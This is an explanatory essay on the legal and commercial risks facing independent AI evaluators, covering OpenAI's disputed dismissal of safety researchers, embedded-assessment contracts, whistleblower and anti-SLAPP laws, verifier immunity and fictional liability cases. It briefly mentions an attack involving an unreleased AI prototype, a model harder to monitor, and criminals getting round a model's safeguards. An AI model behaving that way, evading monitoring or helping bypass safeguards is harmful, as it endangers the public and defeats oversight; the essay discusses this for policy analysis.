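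METR takes no payment from companies for this work, but its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* acknowledges that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given METR access to their models and let it use them for free. METR has also tested some models, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek, without their developers' involvement. An evaluator can do this only after a model is released, when a warning may come too late to stop the danger from spreading.

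### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company can lose their jobs as well as their access. On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, Balesni had also worked on the incident, and Wang managed safety programmes.

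OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details. OpenAI did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

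Korbak's account is very different. He said OpenAI told him, in conversation but not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni argued that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was making up the rules as it went along, and that Korbak had tried to follow them as they stood. They denied leaking information to the press about a new kind of model that would be harder to monitor.

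The other two cases had less to do with METR. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruitment, had asked the IT department to end it, and had reported the mistake within minutes. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems' reasoning open to inspection. He said he had removed sensitive details before sharing documents, and believed OpenAI had put its short-term interests before safety.

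The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI may have good reasons that it can't publish without revealing more about its staff, and Korbak's description of a private conversation is hard to check. But even if OpenAI's account is correct, employees who see a colleague lose his job after working closely with an outside evaluator, and don't know which rule he broke, have good reason to say less to evaluators themselves. The three researchers asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside organisations. This would help the company too, since it could then point to the rule when it disciplined someone.

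### OpenAI's contracts with outside assessors

The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as a reason to restrict outside evaluators. On 12 September its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". Later that month GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended that evaluators working inside AI companies assess them continuously, publish detailed reports at least every three months, and have a clear way to escalate concerns. OpenAI's principles for assessors included time for companies to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*).

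In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Two of them published detailed terms. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the rules on what that team may publish. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions of a six-week project starting in December.

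| Evaluation | What the company could hold back | What the evaluator could tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | Any conclusion that depended on non-public information | Anything based only on public information |
| METR's Frontier Risk Report | Its own non-public information, or its whole participation | Whether removals were important to the conclusions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How removals affected the conclusions, and any refusal to confirm what staff said |
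| Transluce at OpenAI | Confidential information and all results about internal-only models | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

The right to explain what is missing lets Transluce tell readers when OpenAI has refused a request, so they can treat a reassuring report with more caution. This gives OpenAI a reason to refuse less often. Transluce will also give its full, unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there.

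The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious restriction, since an unreleased prototype was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the committee but not the public, and would have to rely on OpenAI to warn potential victims.

The new arrangements also make it harder to learn from staff. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee who isn't on an approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This would deter employees who wanted to raise a concern discreetly. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor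 could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards yet for such work, that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

Transluce said that its access was not comparable to an employee's. In early December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported a similar complaint from Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, who said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training". If that limit prevents Apollo from reaching a conclusion, it should report the question as unresolved.

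Money can create another kind of dependence. Transluce is taking no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. An evaluator that might sell itself to the company it is assessing should disclose that possibility, even if it has refused so far.

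### Which risks are documented?

The evidence for commercial and professional pressure is much stronger than the evidence for lawsuits. METR has said it left out some unflattering claims and that OpenAI could have blocked some of its conclusions. Transluce has published a contract term that keeps certain results from the public. Three safety researchers have lost their jobs, though the reason is in dispute. No court is known to have ruled against an AI evaluator for defamation, disclosure of trade secrets or negligent reassurance.

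The lack of judgments is only weak evidence that the legal risk is small. Independent evaluation of advanced AI is only a few years old, and evaluators who obey their NDAs give developers nothing to sue over. A threatening letter may also stop a small organisation from publishing, and the public would probably never hear about it. Nobody has counted the warnings that evaluators softened or abandoned for this reason.

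Some evaluators have published damaging findings despite depending on AI companies. METR published its damaging account of the Hugging Face attack after working inside OpenAI, and OpenAI then signed another agreement with it. In November, METR reported that Anthropic was using AI to considerably speed up the development of new models, which NPR says alarmed some people in the field. Both companies were under intense public scrutiny at the time, so refusing access would have embarrassed them. A smaller evaluator with a less famous finding might have much less bargaining power.

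## What legal protections should evaluators have?

Evaluators already have some legal protections, but each covers only one kind of risk. A developer's promise not to sue people who test its chatbot doesn't help a contractor who loses her job over a warning, and a whistleblower law doesn't protect an evaluator from being sued by a hospital over a mistaken reassurance. Outside organisations that test unreleased models have the least protection.

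### Safe harbours for testing

A safe harbour is a rule that shields people from legal claims if they meet stated conditions. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asks AI companies to offer a legal and a technical safe harbour to researchers who test public models in good faith. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue. It would treat the testing as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, waive any terms of service that forbid it, and give up claims under a US copyright law that bans bypassing technical locks. Under the technical safe harbour, the company would try not to penalise researchers' accounts, and would offer an appeal if it suspended one by mistake. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney.

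In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Longpre and colleagues thought it most important that the company not be the only judge of whether a researcher acted in good faith. At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide this. Researchers can't rely much on a promise of protection if the company can withdraw it after reading an embarrassing report.

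OpenAI widened its safe harbour to include academic safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal, though it left the exact scope unclear. No company can promise researchers that they won't be prosecuted. US Justice Department policy has said since 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but a later administration could change that policy more easily than a law.

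In 2025 many of the same researchers published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which added a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared centre to pass the reports on to developers. Several developers may need the same report, because a method that gets round one model's safeguards often works on others.

The 2024 proposal covers only released models, so it would not help an evaluator that signed an NDA to test a prototype. It also would not stop a legal claim by a member of the public who had relied on the results.

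### Whistleblower laws

California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish a "covered employee" for reporting a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues. It also bans contracts that prevent such reports, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* called this definition too narrow. Other employees can use California's general whistleblower law, but only to report a violation of the law.

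SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover outside evaluators. Legislators removed contractors from the protections while narrowing the bill to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). LawAI notes that AI companies frequently use contractors for safety testing, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to find a danger. The protections also depend on who receives the report. METR is neither a public authority nor a colleague, so an employee punished for talking to METR could not rely on them.

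| Law | Who is protected | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees only | In force |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Employees | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York's general whistleblower law | Employees and individual contractors | In force |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Employees, self-employed contractors and others who learn of a breach through work | In force; covers breaches of the AI Act since August 2026 |
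| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Employees and independent contractors | Bill, introduced in May 2025 |

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. It protects people who report a substantial and specific danger to the public even if nobody has broken the law, which is useful for evaluators because dangerous capabilities are usually legal.

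The EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law. A dangerous capability is not in itself a breach, although a developer that hid one from the AI Office might be breaking the AI Act. The directive is otherwise unusually generous. It forbids companies to retaliate by cancelling a contract, and it protects the organisation a whistleblower works for, so it might help an evaluator that lost a contract because one of its staff reported a breach. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

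The American bill would protect contractors but has weaknesses. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, asks Congress in its *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026) to ban the use of confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports. The amendments would also protect people who warn the public when other channels have failed, would be futile, or would be too slow for a serious danger.

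Congress may not pass whistleblower protections for AI evaluators soon. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) went to a committee on the day it was introduced. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a broader draft from June, had a section on whistleblowers. The FRONTIER Act, which two of the House's leading members on AI introduced in July, has none, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would also override state rules on transparency, auditing and incident reporting. New York's general whistleblower law should survive because the bill preserves laws that apply to every industry, but the protections in California's SB 53 are less certain. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were also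 drafting a bill that would override state AI laws. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse.

### Laws against suits meant to silence critics

A company can hurt a small evaluator with a weak lawsuit, because the evaluator has to pay lawyers for years before it wins. Lawyers call such a case a SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation. California law lets a defendant sued over speech on a public issue ask the judge to strike the claim at the start. The company must then show it has a realistic chance of winning, and if it fails, it normally pays the defendant's legal costs. The judge who dismissed X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate relied partly on this law.

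Most American states have something similar, but there is no federal version. An EU directive that member states had to adopt by May 2026 lets courts quickly dismiss "manifestly unfounded" claims in cases with a cross-border element. England has a comparable rule only for speech about economic crime.

These laws suit public warnings, and they deal with the cost of defending a case as well as its outcome. They are much less useful to an evaluator that has broken a valid NDA, since the developer may well have a realistic chance of winning.

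### A contractual right to publish

An evaluator that tests unreleased models needs protection in its contract. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) contains a useful pattern, in which a licensed private verifier would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 30 days to publish the report and could make only reasonably necessary removals, for reasons such as security, privacy or trade secrets. It would have to describe and justify each removal, and a government official could review any that looked too broad.

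An evaluator's contract could copy most of this, but the evaluator should do the publishing. A developer could publish on a day when few people would notice and write a flattering summary. The contract might give the developer 14 days to mark confidential passages, after which the evaluator could publish. A neutral lawyer named in the contract could settle disputes within another 14 days. The evaluator should always be free to publish its warning level and say what kind of evidence is missing.

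A common standard would help small evaluators insist on such terms, if enough of them refused work that didn't meet it. METR staff contributed to one called AEF-1, which covers the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations. It is voluntary, so developers can legally reject its terms.

Voluntary standards can still matter in court. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) points out that American judges decide negligence cases by asking what was reasonable, and may consult industry standards to decide. An evaluator that followed AEF-1 could cite it in its defence, and the other side could cite it against an evaluator that ignored it. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In a 1932 case, a court found a tugboat's owner at fault for not having a working radio receiver, although tugs commonly had none, because a radio cost little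 compared with the cargo that was lost. An evaluator that skipped a cheap and obvious test could be negligent even if all its competitors skipped it too.

### State indemnity and shared decisions

Under a state indemnity, the government agrees to pay an evaluator's legal costs and any damages it owes. Unlike immunity, an indemnity still compensates someone hurt by a bad report. No government is known to offer one to independent AI evaluators. The nearest precedent Kierans and colleagues discuss is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the American nuclear industry's liability for an accident at the most insurance it can obtain. They note that the cap does not limit how much harm an accident could do.

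An indemnity would make most sense for tests that a government has requested. The evaluator should have to follow an agreed method and pay a small share of any claim, perhaps 5%, so that it still has a financial reason to be careful. The indemnity should not cover dishonesty.

Evaluators can also spread responsibility by deciding as a group, as the EU's scientific panel does when a majority votes for an alert. This makes it harder for a developer to blame or intimidate one member, but it does not stop a legal claim. In the L'Aquila case, the trial judge convicted all seven men over one meeting, and only the appeal court distinguished what each had said. Members may also assume that someone else has checked the data.

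The FRONTIER bill, by contrast, would require the person leading an assessment to sign a statement that the report is accurate, leaves out nothing important and was written without conflicts of interest. Evaluators could combine the two approaches by having a panel choose the warning level and one named person certify the testing. The organisation should be liable for honest mistakes, rather than the panel members or the person who certifies the testing.

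### Immunity for licensed verifiers

Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of leading AI developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits start in 2028, and the auditors must have expertise in the safety of advanced models and no financial conflicts (Greenberg Traurig, *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

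The FRONTIER bill would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, and would give that verifier far more legal protection than any evaluator has now. If a model it had assessed was involved in a catastrophe, the verifier could be sued for losses only by people who were seriously injured, or by the families of those killed or seriously injured. They would have to prove "willful misconduct" by clear and convincing evidence. The bill takes its definition of this term from a law that shields vaccine makers in emergencies, where it means something worse than recklessness, so a verifier that recklessly cleared a dangerous model would be immune. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the bill went to two House committees on 23 July, so it is still a proposal.

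The case for giving evaluators some immunity from lawsuits is reasonable. Liability for a single disaster could bankrupt any testing organisation, and insurers may refuse coverage. Victims could still sue the developer, which usually has more money and more control over the model. The bill would also give the government power to license and oversee verifiers, so lawsuits would not be the only check on them.

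But the immunity is misplaced, because the bill would protect verifiers more from the consequences of false reassurance than from those of a false alarm. It covers losses from a catastrophe, with almost the same threshold as SB 53 (about 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage). Families could sue for ordinary negligence if a verifier's careless report contributed to ten deaths, but not if it contributed to 100. The immunity also doesn't seem to cover a developer's claim that a mistaken warning had cost it sales, since no catastrophe would have occurred.

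Other proposals would give the legal benefit to the developer. SB 813, introduced in California in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify developers, and certification would have strengthened a developer's defense in lawsuits over injury or property damage. This would reward companies that submit to outside checks. Fathom, a group that supports independent verification, hopes for a competitive market of verifiers. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, and a certificate is worth millions in court, verifiers may compete by being lenient. If a state also shielded verifiers from lawsuits, victims could be left with a weak claim against the developer and none against the verifier. It would be safer to let courts treat the certificate as one piece of evidence that the developer took care, and to ignore it if the developer withheld information or the verifier's testing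 was inadequate.

### Does immunity reward carelessness?

The main objection to protecting evaluators is that they would have less reason to do good work, and that some would sell reassurance to developers. The incentive is real. Suppose a proper test costs $400,000 and a careless one $50,000. The careless test raises the chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model by 5 percentage points, and one such mistake in five leads to a court judgment of $10 million. The expected legal cost of carelessness is

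0.05 × 0.2 × $10 million = $100,000.

This is less than the $350,000 saved, so the threat of a lawsuit would not be enough to make a purely selfish evaluator careful. Removing the threat would make carelessness even more profitable. A government that relies on private evaluators should therefore also be able to suspend them and publish their record of mistakes.

Making protection depend on the evaluator's conduct answers much of the objection. An evaluator would qualify only if it described its methods and results accurately, stated how uncertain the results were, disclosed who paid for the work and any other interests, and promptly corrected serious errors. Seven days would be a sensible limit for corrections, since the FRONTIER bill gives verifiers that long to report that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. SB 53 already gives developers in California similar protection. It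 forbids them to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

The rule needs a fifth condition, that the testing was good enough to support the conclusion. Otherwise, the rule would protect an evaluator who ran a worthless test, described it honestly in an appendix, and still announced on the first page that the model is safe. A court should judge the testing by what the evaluator could have known at the time, and should seek advice from independent experts, which the L'Aquila trial judge did not do.

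Proving conduct can also be expensive. If an honest evaluator needs a full trial to show that it met the conditions, it may soften its next warning to avoid another trial. Courts should decide early whether the protection applies, as they do under California's anti-SLAPP law, and make a company that brings a hopeless claim pay the evaluator's costs.

### Should warnings and reassurances have equal protection?

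The argument for protecting warnings and reassurances equally is that unequal rules distort what evaluators say. If an evaluator could be sued for a mistaken reassurance but not for a mistaken warning, it might warn about everything. False alarms can also do damage, for example by ruining a small developer or leading a hospital to stop using a helpful model.

Even so, mistaken reassurances deserve less protection than mistaken warnings. A developer can answer a mistaken warning in public, supply more data and pay for a retest. The people hurt by a mistaken reassurance are mostly outsiders who had no chance to check it. Evaluators also depend on developers for access and sometimes for money, so they are mainly under pressure to reassure.

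The risk of excessive warnings is smaller than it looks, because an evaluator can do something other than warn or reassure. It can report that the model failed a test for a dangerous capability, and leave open whether the model has that capability. A stricter rule for reassurances would encourage such reports. Pass-or-fail certificates don't allow them, which is another reason to be wary of giving such certificates much legal weight.

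A fair rule would protect an evaluator that issued a warning unless it knew that an important statement in the warning was false or was reckless about whether it was true. An evaluator that reassured people would also lose protection for ordinary carelessness. Confidential warnings to a government institute should have the strongest protection, lost only for deliberate falsehood, because officials can ask for more evidence before anyone suffers much harm.

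### Three fictional cases

Suppose the evaluator in the 40-versus-40 trial publishes the careful version of its warning, with the counts, the full range and the plan for a larger trial. The developer restricts requests for laboratory help and loses $5 million in sales. In the larger trial in March, 18 of 120 people succeed in each group, which rules out a rise of 10 points. The evaluator withdraws the warning two days later, and the developer sues the evaluator.

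The court should dismiss the claim at an early hearing. The warning of a rise that large was wrong, but the evaluator described its evidence accurately, had no hidden interest and corrected the record quickly. Chance alone can produce a result this high, so holding the evaluator liable would punish it for bad luck. Under the rule, the developer must bear its $5 million loss as a cost of selling a product that might be dangerous.

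A second evaluator has the same numbers but announces that the model "doubles amateurs' ability to make biological weapons", even though its statistician had told it in writing that the trial could not support that claim. It doesn't mention that it ran four other trials that found nothing, or that its director owns shares in a rival developer. When journalists point out that nobody in the trial made a weapon, it leaves the statement online for two months.

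This evaluator loses its protection because it knew about the problem before it published. To win, the developer still has to prove a false statement and a financial loss. The evaluator would lose the protection even if a later trial found that the model did help novices, because protection depends on how the evaluator behaved rather than whether it guessed correctly. But the developer would then find it much harder to show that the false part of the statement had caused its losses.

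In the third case, a developer pays an evaluator $300,000 to check a new model's hacking skills before release. The evaluator spends two days on it, makes 50 automated attempts with the model's safeguards switched on, and reports that the model "has no dangerous cyber capability". A group of hospitals reads the report and postpones a security upgrade. Criminals get round the safeguards and use the model to shut down the hospitals' computers, and several patients die.

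The evaluator should have no protection, even if it disclosed its fee and sincerely believed the report, because two days of testing with the safeguards on could not show what the model can do without them. The families would still have to prove the rest of their negligence claim. The evaluator would have kept its protection if it had written that the model failed 50 attempts with its safeguards on, that nobody had tested it without them, and that hospitals should not delay any upgrade because of the result.
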